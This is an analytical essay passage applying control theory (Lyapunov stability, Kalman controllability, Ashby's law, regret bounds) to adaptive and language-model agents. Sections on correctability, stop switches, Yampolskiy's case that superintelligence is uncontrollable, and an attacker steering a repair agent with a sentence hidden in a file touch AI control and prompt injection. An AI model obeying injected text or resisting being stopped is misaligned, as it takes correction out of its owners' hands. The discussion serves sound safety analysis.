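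In a 1983 report, Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues concluded that the existing algorithms could not be serious practical alternatives to other methods of control. But in the 1985 version, published under the same title, they accepted the algorithms where engineers could guarantee stability by other means, such as switching to a backup controller known to be stable. Karl Johan Åström, whose own algorithm was among those criticised, wrote in a commentary printed with the 1985 paper that the discussions had considerably improved the field's understanding. He explained the drift as the result of learning from uninformative data. If the target never changes, many different gains fit the measurements equally well, and a disturbance can push the controller's gains all along the line of values that fit. He advised monitoring how informative the signals are, and adding small test signals or switching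 learning off when they are not informative enough.

Adding test signals only partly solves the problem. Rohrs and colleagues had already warned that even with these signals, a controller may tolerate only extremely small disturbances or modelling errors, and that the signals have to be strong at low frequencies. Kokotovic, Riedle and Praly (1985) also pointed out that very small neglected delays in a machine's response can remove the mathematical property the earlier proofs relied on. Later researchers therefore built limits into the learning rule. In *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control*, Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues proved robustness to such neglected dynamics for linear machines whose whole state the controller can measure. Their rule keeps the learned parameters inside a fixed boundary, which is a more sophisticated version of the ceiling of 10.

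The stability proofs were sound, but the simulated systems failed because the proofs relied on faulty assumptions about the machine. Researchers used the mathematics of stability to find this cause and later to develop a repair. Critics of engineering could cite the simulations as evidence that stability proofs do not hold for real adaptive systems, but that argument would overlook how the failures were explained and repaired.

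### The X-15

An adaptive controller had already helped to destroy one of the three X-15s, rocket planes that the United States flew to the edge of space between 1959 and 1968. At their highest altitudes, the air was so thin that the control surfaces had almost no effect, but during the descent the surfaces became effective again within a minute or two. The destroyed plane carried an adaptive system, the MH-96, to cope with these changes. According to NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971), the MH-96 raised its gain until the controls began to oscillate on the verge of instability, and then adjusted the gain to keep the oscillation small.

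This rule is more cautious than the imaginary autopilot's, since it lowers the gain at the first sign of oscillation. It mostly worked. The MH-96 flew 65 times, and pilots considered it superior to the fixed-gain system for flights out of the atmosphere because it damped the aircraft's swings earlier in the descent. But the rule relied on detecting the oscillation. On two flights, large commands saturated the electronics and masked the signal that the system used to monitor its own stability, so the system raised the gain further, past the safe value.

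On 15 November 1967 the X-15 broke up, killing its pilot, Major Michael Adams. According to *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014), this remains the only accident in which a crew died aboard an aerospace vehicle with an adaptive flight control system. *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, by Barshi, Statler and Orr, reconstructs the sequence. One minute after launch, sparks from the motor of an untested experiment disturbed the electrical system. The aircraft drifted off its heading, and about three minutes later Adams reported a spin. He came out of the spin into an upside-down dive. Seven seconds later the MH-96, the adaptive control system, began driving the control surfaces back and forth between their limits at maximum speed. The aircraft started to break up 17 seconds after that.

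The MH-96 adaptive system was unstable in the last half minute, but its instability does not explain the spin. Barshi and colleagues attribute the aircraft's destruction to the loads from the oscillation, which Adams could probably have prevented by switching the system off. They attribute much of what came before to other causes, including an instrument that showed different quantities in different modes and ground controllers who kept telling Adams that the flight looked good.

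In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky asked whether a modern adaptive controller would have saved the aircraft. They simulated the X-15 with the MH-96 and represented the electrical fault as an 80% loss of effectiveness in one control surface. The simulated aircraft drifted, left its planned path near its highest point and went into a spinning dive, much as the real one had. When they replaced the MH-96 with a controller designed by Lyapunov's method, the simulated aircraft completed the flight despite the same fault.

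Two features of the new controller correspond to the weaknesses of the old one. It limits the size of its learned parameters, and before learning from an error it subtracts the part caused by a control surface reaching its limit. *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* (Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, 2010) extends the comparison with a controller of the same kind. But the earlier paper goes too far in concluding that all of the roughly 200 X-15 flights would have been safe with modern controllers. Its evidence is one simulated failure, whose size the researchers chose, and a controller could not have corrected the instruments or the advice from the ground.

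### Agents that change more than a gain

The autopilot and the MH-96 adjust a few numbers. An agent built on a language model can also choose between tools, rearrange the steps of its work and revise its goals, and the critics would say these are the changes that matter. *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems* (Eslami and Yu, 2026) extends Lyapunov's method to such agents. It defines agency as the authority to change parts of the control system while the system runs, and distinguishes five levels, each including those below it.

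| Level | What the agent may change as it runs | What the change adds to the dynamics |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | A fixed rule, with some delay from sensing and computing |
| 2 | Its memory and parameters | A rule that varies over time |
| 3 | Which of several prepared tools or strategies it uses | Sudden switches between rules |
| 4 | How its components are connected | Jumps in the structure of the system |
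| 5 | Its goals and its own design | An objective that moves |

Switching between strategies can make an agent unstable even when each strategy is stable by itself. After each switch, the error can rise before the new strategy brings it down, and if the agent keeps switching too soon, these rises add up. This can happen even if the agent always chooses the strategy that looks best at the moment. One remedy is to require a minimum gap between the thresholds for switching one way and switching back. For example, the thermostat has a one-degree gap and the room's temperature never changes by more than half a degree in ten minutes, so the valve can switch at most once every twenty minutes.

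Eslami and Yu combine the effects in what they call a stability budget. In the version they simulate, the margin that remains is

λ = γ − Lρ − βτ − (ln ν)/T

Here γ is the rate at which the system recovers when nothing about it changes, not a learning speed. The other terms are subtracted from that rate: Lρ accounts for learning at speed ρ, βτ for a delay τ, and the last term for switching every T seconds on average, when each switch can multiply V by ν. The full budget has two more terms, for changes of design and of structure. If the margin is positive, the system is stable. An agent that learns faster or waits longer for its tools must therefore switch less often.

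The paper tests the budget on a simulated system with two quantities and two controllers. With no delay and no learning, the formula requires at least 1.30 seconds between switches. The simulated limit was close to this, at 1.2 seconds in the paper's text and 1.35 in a caption. In a second test, the system settled with slow learning, rare switching and a short delay, which left a margin of +0.217. It diverged with fast learning, frequent switching and a longer delay, which gave a margin of −4.662.

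The second test is weaker evidence than it appears, because in the equations as printed, the learned parameter responds to the system but never acts on it. Switching and delay alone must have caused the divergence. Staying within the budget is also sufficient for stability but not necessary, so a system can exceed it and still be stable. Two runs are slim evidence for treating a negative margin as a reliable warning of instability, as Eslami and Yu do.

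The theorem behind the full budget has a more serious problem. It requires V to be at least a fixed multiple of the squared size of the whole state, including everything the agent has learned. It also requires V to keep shrinking towards zero while the learned parameters stay constant. If those parameters are not zero, the two requirements cannot both hold, because the parameters keep V above a positive minimum. The imaginary autopilot shows why the requirements are wrong. Its error vanishes while its gain settles at 2.41, and it should keep that gain. A narrower theorem in the same paper, which covers only learning and switching, avoids the problem by measuring only the controlled system's distance from its target. The same change could probably repair the general theorem.

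### State and distance for a language-model agent

Eslami and Yu set aside the ambiguity of instructions in ordinary language, and they acknowledge that the constants in their budget may be hard to verify for a language model. These constants depend on how much a change in what the agent has learned can change what it does. For the autopilot, a slightly higher gain means a slightly stronger correction. For an agent that keeps notes, deleting the word "not" from a note may reverse its behavior, while rewriting a whole page may have no effect.

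The state of the agent that repairs software faults is easy to specify. It consists of the model's weights, the stored notes, the present context and the contents of the files it works on, all of which a computer can record exactly. The law of motion is a program that anyone with access can run, although it gives probabilities of future states because the program makes random choices. Running the program shows what happens from one starting point, whereas a proof of stability has to cover all the starting points nearby. The proof for the autopilot uses three short equations, but nobody has a description of a language model simple enough to support such a proof.

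Distance is harder to measure. Comparing behaviour directly, for instance by giving two agents the same tasks and measuring how much their action probabilities differ, is better than counting the words that differ between their notes, for the reason just given. For the misleading-note test proposed earlier, a tester could copy the agent, plant the note in one copy only, give both copies the same work and track the gap in their rates of successful repair. Because the copies are compared with each other, both can keep learning without the test penalising improvement.

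Such a test has to measure more than the success rate. In the trial by Mirtaheri and colleagues, for example, the agents scored better with experience but checked their work less. The trial did not show that skipping checks would have led to a breakdown. Still, the pattern resembles the autopilot's rising gain, because the score improved while a protection against unusual cases weakened. A tester who recorded only the score would have missed this.

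There is no agreed way to measure the distance between two sets of values. One could infer an agent's values from its choices in a set of test cases, but two agents that choose alike in every test case may choose differently in a case outside the set. A measured distance of zero would therefore not mean that their values were the same. The claim that an agent's values are stable has no definite content until someone specifies which choices would count as evidence of a change.

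The first of the four readings of "does not apply" therefore fails as a general claim about adaptive agents, since the self-tuning autopilot is an adaptive agent and has been proved stable. The reading still has some force for values, as long as nobody has defined a distance between them. The claim that adaptive agents are unstable is true of some designs, such as the algorithms that Rohrs and colleagues studied, but false of others. The objection that stability is the wrong goal is fair if stability means unchanging behaviour, but Lyapunov's definitions do not require behaviour to stay the same.

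The most defensible reading is that nobody can currently establish the stability of a language-model agent with an open-ended task, although this has not been proved impossible. Engineers could establish stability for the autopilot because they knew how it learned, how large the delay could be and where to cap its gain. For the repair agent's conduct, they have at most a month of tests against the disturbances somebody thought to try. Good behavior during those tests does not establish stability, since the autopilot also looked excellent, but for only 15 minutes.

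## Controllability as steering and as the power to correct

People usually call a machine controllable if they can keep it from doing harm, and the opening chapter of *Complex Engineered Systems* uses the word about as broadly. Control engineers call a system controllable if inputs can bring it from any state to any other. Meeting the engineers' definition is neither necessary nor sufficient for a system to be harmless, so the critique may hold for one meaning and not the other.

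### Kalman's test

The engineers' definition of controllability is exact for linear systems, in which effects are proportional to causes. Kalman (1963), in *Mathematical Description of Linear Dynamical Systems*, called such a system completely controllable if no choice of coordinates splits its state variables into two groups such that neither the inputs nor the first group affects the second.

The condition about coordinates matters because an input can affect every variable in a system and still be unable to control some combination of them. In one of Kalman's examples, a voltage source feeds an inductor and a capacitor, and it can change both the magnetic flux in the inductor and the charge on the capacitor. But if the two components match, the source changes both quantities equally and both fade at the same rate. The circuit is then uncontrollable, because no voltage can alter the difference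 between the two quantities.

A linear system that moves in steps obeys

x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t)

where the array A describes how the state changes by itself and B describes how the input enters. To test a system with n variables, write the columns B, AB, A²B and so on up to Aⁿ⁻¹B side by side. The system is controllable exactly when this array has rank n, which means that n of its columns point in independent directions. B is the direction in which an input pushes the state now, and AB is the direction in which a push from one step earlier is moving it by now. If pushes at different times point in enough different directions, some combination of them reaches any target.

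Suppose a system has two variables. The first doubles at every step and the second halves, so A = diag(2, 0.5). Whether the system is controllable depends on where the input enters.

| The input reaches | B | AB | Rank | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the first variable | (1, 0) | (2, 0) | 1 | Uncontrollable but stabilisable |
| Only the second variable | (0, 1) | (0, 0.5) | 1 | Uncontrollable and not stabilisable |
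| Both equally | (1, 1) | (2, 0.5) | 2 | Controllable |

If the input reaches only the first variable, an input of −1.5 times that variable makes it halve at every step instead of doubling. The input cannot influence the second variable, but that variable shrinks by itself, from 8 to below 0.01 in ten steps. Engineers call a system stabilisable if everything its inputs cannot control dies away like this. If the input reaches only the second variable, an error of 0.01 in the first grows past 10 in ten steps, and no input can prevent it. Both systems fail Kalman's test with the same rank, although only one of them can be kept safe, so calling a system "uncontrollable" does not show how dangerous it is.

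If the input reaches both variables, inputs of 2/3 and then −1/3 take the state from (0, 0) to (1, 0), but no input can keep it there. Holding the first variable at 1 requires an input of −1 at every step, holding the second at 0 requires an input of 0, and there is only one input. Controllability guarantees only that the system can reach a state, and most owners also want it to stay there.

Engineers value controllability mainly because it lets them use feedback to give a linear system any chosen rates of growth and decay. A theorem that Kalman describes as one of the two main results in this area shows that this is possible if and only if the system is completely controllable. In the stabilisable example, no feedback can change the rate at which the second variable halves, but that rate is already adequate for safety.

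### Stopping, redirecting and repairing

Correctability is the practical power of people to stop, redirect or repair an agent. They must be able to return it to an acceptable state from the states it is likely to get into, before it does serious harm. Safety usually requires only correctability. For example, a room with only a furnace is uncontrollable in July because the furnace can't cool it, but the room endangers nobody as long as the owner can turn the furnace off.

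Controllability requires that inputs can reach every state, including the harmful ones, which is more than the power to correct requires. But it requires only that a suitable input exist, not that anyone can find it, has the authority to send it or can send it in time. The pilot of the X-15 had a suitable input, the switch for the adaptive control system, but only seconds to realise he needed it.

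The difference is even larger for software. The owner of the agent that repairs software faults can overwrite its weights, its notes and the files it works on, and so can move it from any state to any other in a single step. In the engineers' sense, the agent is about as controllable as anything could be. But an owner who wants it never to delete a customer's data doesn't know which of its countless possible states would prevent that, so being able to set the agent's state isn't enough to control its behaviour.

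The owner can still use that power for repair, by restoring last week's notes and files if the agent worked well then. But a backup cannot recall an email or a payment. The owner's ability to correct the agent also depends on how soon somebody notices a fault and how much of the damage can be undone, which Kalman's test does not measure.

### How many parts need an input

A critic might reply that complex systems have too many interacting parts for anyone to steer. Liu, Slotine and Barabási tested a version of this objection on 37 real networks in *Controllability of complex networks* (2011). They seldom knew how strongly one part influenced another, so they used a weaker property, structural controllability. A network is structurally controllable if some choice of strengths for its existing links passes Kalman's test. If one choice passes, almost every choice does.

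The number of separate inputs needed to control a network depends on its wiring. In a chain, where each part influences the next, one input to the first part is enough. If one part influences three others directly, a signal sent to it moves all three in fixed proportions, so setting all four parts independently takes three inputs. Liu and colleagues proved a general rule for this count and found results they had not expected.

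| Network | Parts | Inputs needed, as a share of parts |
|---|---|---|
| Gene regulation in yeast | 4,441 | 96.5% |
| Web pages at one university | 325,729 | 67.7% |
| Texas power grid | 4,889 | 32.5% |
| Nervous system of a roundworm | 297 | 16.5% |
| Staff of a manufacturing company | 77 | 1.3% |

Gene-regulation networks, whose purpose is control, were among the hardest to control. Controlling them required inputs to a group of about 80% of their parts. For the manufacturing company, the group was one employee, or 1.3% of the parts.

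*Nodal dynamics, not degree distributions, determine the structural controllability of complex networks* (Cowan, Chastain and colleagues, 2011) accepts the mathematics but rejects the assumption that a part receiving no influence keeps its value for ever unless the network data include a link from that part to itself. Real parts rarely behave like this. Proteins break down, animals die, and the activity of a nerve cell returns to its resting level. If each part fades at its own rate, the effect of a signal sent to all of them lasts longer in some than in others, so a well-timed series of signals can set them independently. The two-variable example with one input reaching both works the same way. When the calculation includes this fading, nearly every network needs exactly one input, whatever its wiring.

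Cowan and colleagues called their result "neither reasonable nor practical" for real networks, and took this as a reason to stop counting inputs. They consider it more important to know whether a system is almost uncontrollable. Suppose the input in the example acts on the second variable only a thousandth as strongly as on the first. The rank is still 2, so the system passes Kalman's test. But moving the second variable from 0 to 1 in two steps and returning the first to 0 takes inputs of about −667 and 1,333, and the first variable swings to −667 on the way, so an engineer would treat the system as uncontrollable. Cowan and colleagues also point out that holding several quantities at chosen values requires at least as many independent inputs as quantities.

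The answer changes again if the model places the changing quantities on the links instead of the parts. *Controlling edge dynamics in complex networks* (2011) uses such a model and finds gene-regulation networks particularly easy to control. The figure for yeast therefore depends on a modelling assumption as well as on yeast itself, so it is not evidence that living systems resist control. All these results assume fixed links, so they apply to an adaptive network only while its links change slowly.

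In *Target control of complex networks* (2014), Jianxi Gao, Barabási and colleagues later wrote that controlling an entire network is typically neither feasible nor necessary. They studied how to control a chosen subset of its parts, which is closer to what a doctor or a grid operator wants.

### Ashby's law and the good regulator

Critics of control also appeal to two theorems from cybernetics, the mid-twentieth-century study of control and communication in machines and animals. The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby developed both, alone or with others.

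The law of requisite variety follows from counting. Suppose a technician faces twelve possible faults and knows four repairs, and each repair leads to a different result for each fault. Each repair can produce a working machine for only one fault, so the four repairs can do so for at most four faults. The same limit applies to any other result, so the twelve faults lead to at least 12/4 = 3 different results, whichever repairs the technician chooses. To get the same result every time, the technician needs twelve repairs. If variety is the logarithm of the number of possibilities, the variety of the results is at least the variety of the disturbances minus the variety of the responses.

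A thermostat copes with endless kinds of weather using only two responses, but it doesn't break this law because the law's condition isn't met. Wind and an open window that remove equal heat count as one disturbance, and the owner accepts any temperature within half a degree as the same result. More generally, Gershenson and Heylighen argue in *How can we think the complex?* that it doesn't matter how complicated the causes of a deviation are, as long as the controller can counteract it. They still expect that nobody will ever control complex systems completely, and advise organisations to keep as many different interventions available as they can.

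The same condition explains why a stop switch with only two positions can be so powerful. Switching the agent off produces the same result whatever it was doing, so the law sets no limit on how many kinds of misbehaviour the switch can end. This works only if stopping is safe, as it is for an agent editing files but not for an aircraft in flight. Steering the agent to the best result in every situation does require a large repertoire of responses. A technician with twelve repairs available can still choose the wrong one, so meeting the law's condition is necessary for control but not sufficient.

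The proof of Conant and Ashby's 1970 theorem shows that the simplest of the best regulators gives each situation a fixed response. The best regulators are those that make the results vary as little as possible. If a regulator responds to one situation sometimes in one way and sometimes in another, with different results, always choosing one of the two would never make the results vary more. Varying the response therefore adds complexity without making the regulator more successful. This result is much weaker than the theorem's well-known slogan, that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. It is also much weaker than Conant and Ashby's own conclusion, quoted by Yampolskiy (2022) in *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, that a regulator which is as successful and as simple as possible "must be isomorphic with the system being regulated", meaning that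 it must match the system part for part.

Here, "model" means only that fixed rule. The rule may assign the same response to many different situations, and the proof doesn't require the regulator to simulate the system or predict it. The theorem doesn't show that a regulator needs a model if it achieves less than the best possible result. It also doesn't show that the results are good, since a cellar whose furnace never lights can have a very steady temperature and still be unheated.

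*Agent cybernetics* is a recent attempt to apply such ideas to agents built on language models. In *The Agent Use of Agent Beings*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) turn six laws of cybernetics into six design principles. Their version of requisite variety requires that an agent's possible outputs and its internal states each be at least as varied as its environment. The agent needs to understand its situation well enough to choose the right tool, and it needs enough tools to act on that understanding.

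The principle is sensible advice, and it identifies two separate ways an agent can fall short, but it is doubtful as a theorem because the paper carries over the inequality without the condition that makes it true. Agents repair a company's software even though its code, staff and customers can be in far more states than any agent can represent, because most differences between those states don't matter to the repair. Applying the principle requires a count of the differences that call for different actions, and nobody has such a count for an open-ended task.

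Another of their laws bears more directly on correction. A regulator must receive and send corrective information at least as fast as disturbances require. Wang and colleagues apply this law, like the others, to an agent that regulates its surroundings, but it applies equally to a person who regulates an agent. Someone who answers yes or no once a minute supplies at most 60 bits an hour, far too few to choose each of the thousands of actions an agent may take in that time, though a command to stop takes only one bit. Wang and colleagues also recommend that an agent's software restate the original task at intervals to counter the gradual drift that long contexts cause. If the agent keeps violating its goal despite such corrections, they recommend that the goal be revised or that the agent refer the matter to a person, which builds an opportunity for correction into the agent's design.

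### Steering a language model with prompts

The most common input to a language model is a prompt. In 2023, Bhargava and colleagues found that a prompt of ten tokens (words or pieces of words) or fewer could often make the models of the time produce a chosen next token, sometimes even one that would otherwise have been very unlikely. Steering a conversation would require far more control than forcing a single token.

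Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) extended the question to whole dialogues in *GenCtrl*. They choose a measurable feature of the output, such as sentence length. The reachable set is the set of values that some sequence of prompts can produce from a given opening, and the controllable set is the set of values reachable from nearly all openings. Unlike Kalman's definition, this one concerns a feature of the output, which is what a user cares about, rather than the whole state.

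They estimate these sets by sampling, and they prove how many samples are enough without assuming anything about how the model works. If the feature has N possible values, then

m ≥ max(N, log(δ/N)/log(1 − p))

samples will, with probability at least 1 − δ, include every value that turns up with probability p or more. For ten values, 104 samples give 95% confidence of finding every value that at least one prompt in twenty produces.

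In the main experiment, a user asked small models, with three or four billion parameters, for a story with a given degree of formality from 0 to 1, and a program scored the result. For up to five turns, the user then told the model the requested score, the score it had achieved, and whether the story was too formal or too informal. Without examples in the prompt, none of the three models was fully controllable within five turns. With five examples, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B could reach the whole range to within 0.1, but SmolLM3-3B still could not. The models often overshot despite the detailed feedback.

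Results varied widely by task. Gemma3-4B produced strings of a requested length almost perfectly. When asked for a specific number of objects between 0 and 20, the best image model was typically off by about 3.5, and no prompt gave proper control over colour saturation. Control improved with size among Qwen models of up to 14 billion parameters, so the far larger models of late 2026 may well do better on such tasks. Without examples, even the largest of those Qwen models missed the requested formality by about 0.25 on average, compared with 0.33 for outputs chosen at random.

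These experiments show that a model able to produce a given output may not produce it when asked. A model can be fully controllable in the sense of *GenCtrl* if every degree of formality results from some request, even if a request for 0.3 yields 0.6. Cheng and colleagues therefore measure separately how well outputs match requests. A user needs a model that is controllable and matches requests well, and also needs to know which prompt produces which result.

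The guarantee is limited in a way that matters for safety, because the theorem shows only that prompts of the sampled kind rarely produce a value missing from the sample. It does not support the paper's stronger statement that such a value is unreachable with high probability. A tester would need about 5.3 million samples to find, with the same confidence as before, an output that one prompt in a million produces. An attacker who searches for that prompt deliberately may need far fewer. The paper also notes that the guarantee no longer holds if the source of the prompts changes.

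Kalman's definition of controllability does not distinguish an owner's inputs from an attacker's. The repair agent reads its owner's instructions, a customer's bug report and the comments in a file as parts of one context, so an attacker can steer it by hiding a sentence in a file. Making the agent more reliably steerable by prompts also increases what a stranger's prompt can do. As Yampolskiy puts it, "If a random user is allowed to control AI you are not controlling it." The owner wants an agent that is correctable from one source of inputs and hard to steer from all others, and a high score for controllability by prompting does not show that the agent meets both conditions.

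### Yampolskiy's case that advanced AI is uncontrollable

Yampolskiy makes the most sweeping argument against control. It concerns the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself. It distinguishes four types of control by what a self-driving car does when a passenger says "Please stop the car!" Under explicit control, the car stops at once, even in the middle of a highway. Under implicit control, it pulls over at the first safe place. Under aligned control, it guesses that the passenger wants a toilet and drives to a rest stop. Under delegated control, it does not wait for an order and takes the passenger to the gym because it has judged that a workout would be good for them.

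Yampolskiy sets out to prove that none of the four types of control can provide both control and safety with complete certainty. His counterexample to explicit control is the order "Disobey!", which an AI violates whether it obeys or not. Delegated control leaves the AI in charge, so people have no control. The two intermediate types trade some control for some safety and guarantee neither.

The paradox is valid, but it proves only that no person or machine can obey every order that a sentence can express. It also depends on an order about orders, which a simple control such as a brake pedal cannot transmit. Yampolskiy himself calls a program that plays noughts and crosses fully controllable, and that program escapes the paradox only because nobody can give it such an order. Owners can likewise limit the most important safety commands to a few that don't contradict themselves, such as stop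 and restore.

Elsewhere in the paper, Yampolskiy uses a different standard. Complete control over an intelligence would include the ability to set its IQ to between 70 and 80, remove its ability to remember faces, or give it any moral code. This resembles Kalman's definition, which requires that inputs can reach every state. But Yampolskiy adds that "most importantly", remaining in control means having the final say in what the system does. That is much closer to correctability, and it is easy to have one kind of control without the other. For example, a dog's owner cannot set its intelligence or tastes but has the final say on whether it goes out.

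Yampolskiy concludes that less intelligent agents cannot permanently control more intelligent ones. This is a claim about who has the final say, but his proofs are about complete control and complete certainty. To connect the two, he argues that people cannot model a superintelligence and that Ashby showed such a model to be necessary for successful control. Ashby's theorem does not show that such a model is needed, because its "model" can be as crude as a rule for when to press a switch. The paper also cites undecidability results, which concern prediction and belong with that subject.

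Stuart Russell had already replied that engineers don't have to control an arbitrary machine, since they can design one that is controllable. Yampolskiy accepts this in theory but thinks safety researchers are unlikely to build the first general AI. A leading machine-learning conference draws about 10,000 people and its safety workshop about 100, so he estimates that even if safety researchers were ten times as productive as others, their chance of building it first would be about 9%. Workshop attendance is poor evidence of how a handful of companies design their systems. More importantly, Yampolskiy is now arguing that a controllable design is unlikely rather than impossible, and people can change the odds by designing systems differently.

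The paper's argument is stronger where Yampolskiy asks for evidence. In 2022 he knew of no control mechanism that anyone had shown to work up to the level of superintelligence, and it is reasonable to want one before building such a system. He also quotes the worry that people might come to depend on machines so heavily that turning them off would amount to suicide. This is a serious threat to correctability even without a theorem, because the switch would still work but using it would do people too much harm. His own recommendations include an "undo" button for any decision to put AI in charge, which makes sense only if people can have incomplete control that is still valuable. Whether a more capable agent would leave the button alone depends on how it responds to the prospect of being stopped, which these proofs do not address.

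### What remains of the critique for controllability

The claim that controllability is meaningless for adaptive agents is the weakest of the four readings of "does not apply". The definition needs only a state and inputs, and *GenCtrl* measures a version of controllability in models without examining their inner workings. Whether an agent is controllable depends on which inputs and outputs are considered, so a general claim that adaptive agents are uncontrollable cannot be right either.

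A more plausible view is that nobody can establish full controllability for an agent with open-ended tasks. If six independent qualities of an agent's work are each graded from one to ten, there are a million possible combinations of grades, and the sampling theorem requires at least a million samples for every starting point. To avoid this, Cheng and colleagues recommend grading outputs more coarsely, for instance as safe or unsafe. With two grades, 72 samples give the same confidence as 104 samples with ten grades.

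That recommendation also supports the most defensible reading, that full controllability is the wrong goal. If inputs can drive an agent into every state, then someone, possibly a stranger, can drive it into harmful ones, and its owner gains nothing from most of the others. The critics are right to drop this demand for adaptive agents, though engineers rarely impose it on other systems either. The repair agent's owner needs to be able to stop it, keep strangers from steering it, and restore its notes and files before the damage spreads. An agent that learns every day can still meet these requirements.

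## Optimality without a fixed objective or a known world

An owner who can stop the repair agent and restore its files will also want it to do good work. The strictest standard engineers have for good work is optimality. A policy is a rule that picks each action from what the agent has observed so far, and in symbols a policy π* is optimal if

E_M[J(π*)] ≤ E_M[J(π)] for every policy π in Π

where J is the cost to keep low, Π is the set of available policies, and E_M is the average over what the world may do according to a model M. Changing J, Π or M can make a different policy optimal.

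The objective, the available policies and the way the world responds to them are all fixed for an ordinary thermostat, but each can change for the repair agent. In January the company counts repairs that pass its tests, but after a break-in in June it cares more about security. Nobody can identify the best policy for the whole year until the company decides how to weigh passing tests against security. In March the agent writes itself a new tool, which gives it policies it didn't have in February, so the policy that was optimal then may no longer be, even though the agent works as well as before. The staff and the agent also keep rewriting the code, which changes the odds that a given kind of patch will work.

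An engineer can again enlarge the state, this time to include the company's priorities, and assign a probability to each way they might shift. Optimality then stays meaningful for changes that someone can list in advance, but the engineer has to know more and more to find the optimum.

### Good enough

The economist Herbert Simon proposed a less demanding standard in the 1950s and called it satisficing. The agent sets an acceptable level, looks at options one at a time and takes the first that reaches it. If acceptable options are easy to find, the agent raises the level, and if they aren't, it lowers it. It doesn't need a list of all the options or their probabilities. It also doesn't need to weigh different aims against each other, because it can set a separate requirement for each. For example, it can require a patch to pass the tests, stay under 200 lines and be finished within the hour.

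Satisficing can come close to the optimum. Suppose each attempt at a repair produces a patch whose quality is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and the computing for each attempt subtracts 2 points. An agent that knows this should take the first patch above 80, because at that level one more attempt would gain 2 points on average, which only offsets the deduction. It averages 80 points per repair after deductions. An agent that doesn't know the odds averages 75 if it takes the first patch above 60, but only 57.5 if it holds out for one above 95. In this example, setting the threshold 20 points too low loses 5 points per repair, while setting it 15 points too high loses 22.5.

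Minai's demand for behaviour that is almost always acceptable to almost everyone is a form of satisficing. It has the same weakness as an objective, since an agent can meet every standard and still do harm that the standards don't cover.

### What "no free lunch" rules out

A theorem Wolpert and Macready published in 1997 seems to rule out any general claim that one search method beats another. Suppose three options each score 0 or 1, which allows eight tables of scores. An agent tries option A and finds a 1. Four tables remain, and option B scores 1 in two of them and 0 in the other two, so the agent has learned nothing about B. Averaged over all eight tables, every order of search therefore does equally well, even one that depends on what the agent finds. Wolpert and Macready proved this for any finite set of options and scores, as long as the search never tries an option twice.

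So no method is best for an agent that knows nothing about the problems it will meet, but some methods can still be better than others on the problems people actually have. The average gives every table equal weight, and nearly all large tables have no pattern. With 100 options, fewer than one table in a million has a description at least 20 per cent shorter than the table itself. Software faults have patterns (a careless programmer's files tend to contain several faults), and an agent that uses these patterns will beat one that doesn't.

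### A guarantee without a model

Some guarantees hold for every possible sequence of events, with no model at all. They promise that an agent will do nearly as well as certain alternatives, which may not be very well. The usual measure is regret, the gap between the agent's total loss and that of the best fixed choice in hindsight. Freund and Schapire's Hedge algorithm, from the 1990s, keeps regret low among N options, which might be ten ways of going about a repair:

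1. Give every option a weight of 1.
2. Pick an option at random, with probability proportional to its weight.
3. Observe the loss of every option in this round, on a scale from 0 to 1.
4. Multiply each option's weight by e^(−η × its loss), where η is the learning rate, and return to step 2.

The proof tracks the total weight over T rounds. It starts at N and can never fall below the weight of the best option, which ends at e^(−ηL*) if that option's total loss is L*. In each round the total shrinks at least by the factor e^(−ηℓ + η²/8), where ℓ is the loss Hedge expects in that round. If L is the sum of these expected losses, then

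e^(−ηL*) ≤ N e^(−ηL + η²T/8)

and taking logarithms gives

L − L* ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/8

The first term accounts for regret from learning slowly, and the second for regret from overreacting to single rounds. Setting η = √(8 ln N / T) balances them and limits the regret to at most √((T/2) ln N). With 10 options and 10,000 rounds, η is 0.043, so a full loss reduces an option's weight by about 4%. The regret is at most about 107, or 0.011 a round.

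The bound holds even if an adversary chooses the losses in advance. It doesn't contradict the no-free-lunch theorem, because in a world without patterns all ten options do about equally badly, so it is easy to match the best of them.

Comparison with a fixed choice is also a weak standard when the world changes. Suppose one option loses nothing in the first 5,000 rounds and one unit in each of the next 5,000, and another option does the reverse. Each loses 5,000 in total, so Hedge can lose slightly more than 5,000 and still meet its guarantee. An agent that started with the first option and switched after round 5,000 would lose nothing.

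Hedge also requires the loss that every option would have incurred, but the repair agent observes only the result of the patch it tried. Researchers call this a bandit problem. *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (Arora, Dekel and Tewari, 2012) cites a regret bound of √(7TN ln N) for EXP3, a standard bandit algorithm. With the same numbers, this bound is about 1,270, twelve times the bound for Hedge.

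### When choices change the world

A quick, careless patch makes the next repair harder. Ordinary regret does not account for this, because it compares the agent's loss in each round with what another choice would have lost in that round, in code that the agent's earlier patches have already made messy. Arora and colleagues point out that this comparison describes an impossible situation, in which the world reacts to one series of choices while the agent makes another. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) even claims that ordinary regret has no natural interpretation against an opponent that adapts.

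An agent can even achieve low regret by making every option worse. If some action always causes every option to incur the maximum loss in the next round, an agent that repeats it has almost no regret, because any other choice in those rounds would have incurred the same loss.

Arora and colleagues therefore define policy regret, which compares the agent's loss with what it would have lost had it followed the other course from the beginning. If f_t is the loss in round t, given all choices so far, and X_1, …, X_T are the agent's choices, then

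policy regret = E[Σ f_t(X_1, …, X_t)] − min_y Σ f_t(y, …, y)

No algorithm can keep policy regret low against an unrestricted adaptive opponent. Any algorithm makes some first choice y with a probability p above zero. The opponent can assign no loss in the first round, then a loss of 1 in every later round if the first choice was y, and no loss otherwise. Over T rounds, the agent's expected loss is p(T − 1), while an agent that always chose another option would lose nothing. With ten options, the most likely first choice has a probability of at least a tenth, so the expected policy regret over 10,000 rounds can be about 1,000 or more, even though the ordinary regret is zero.

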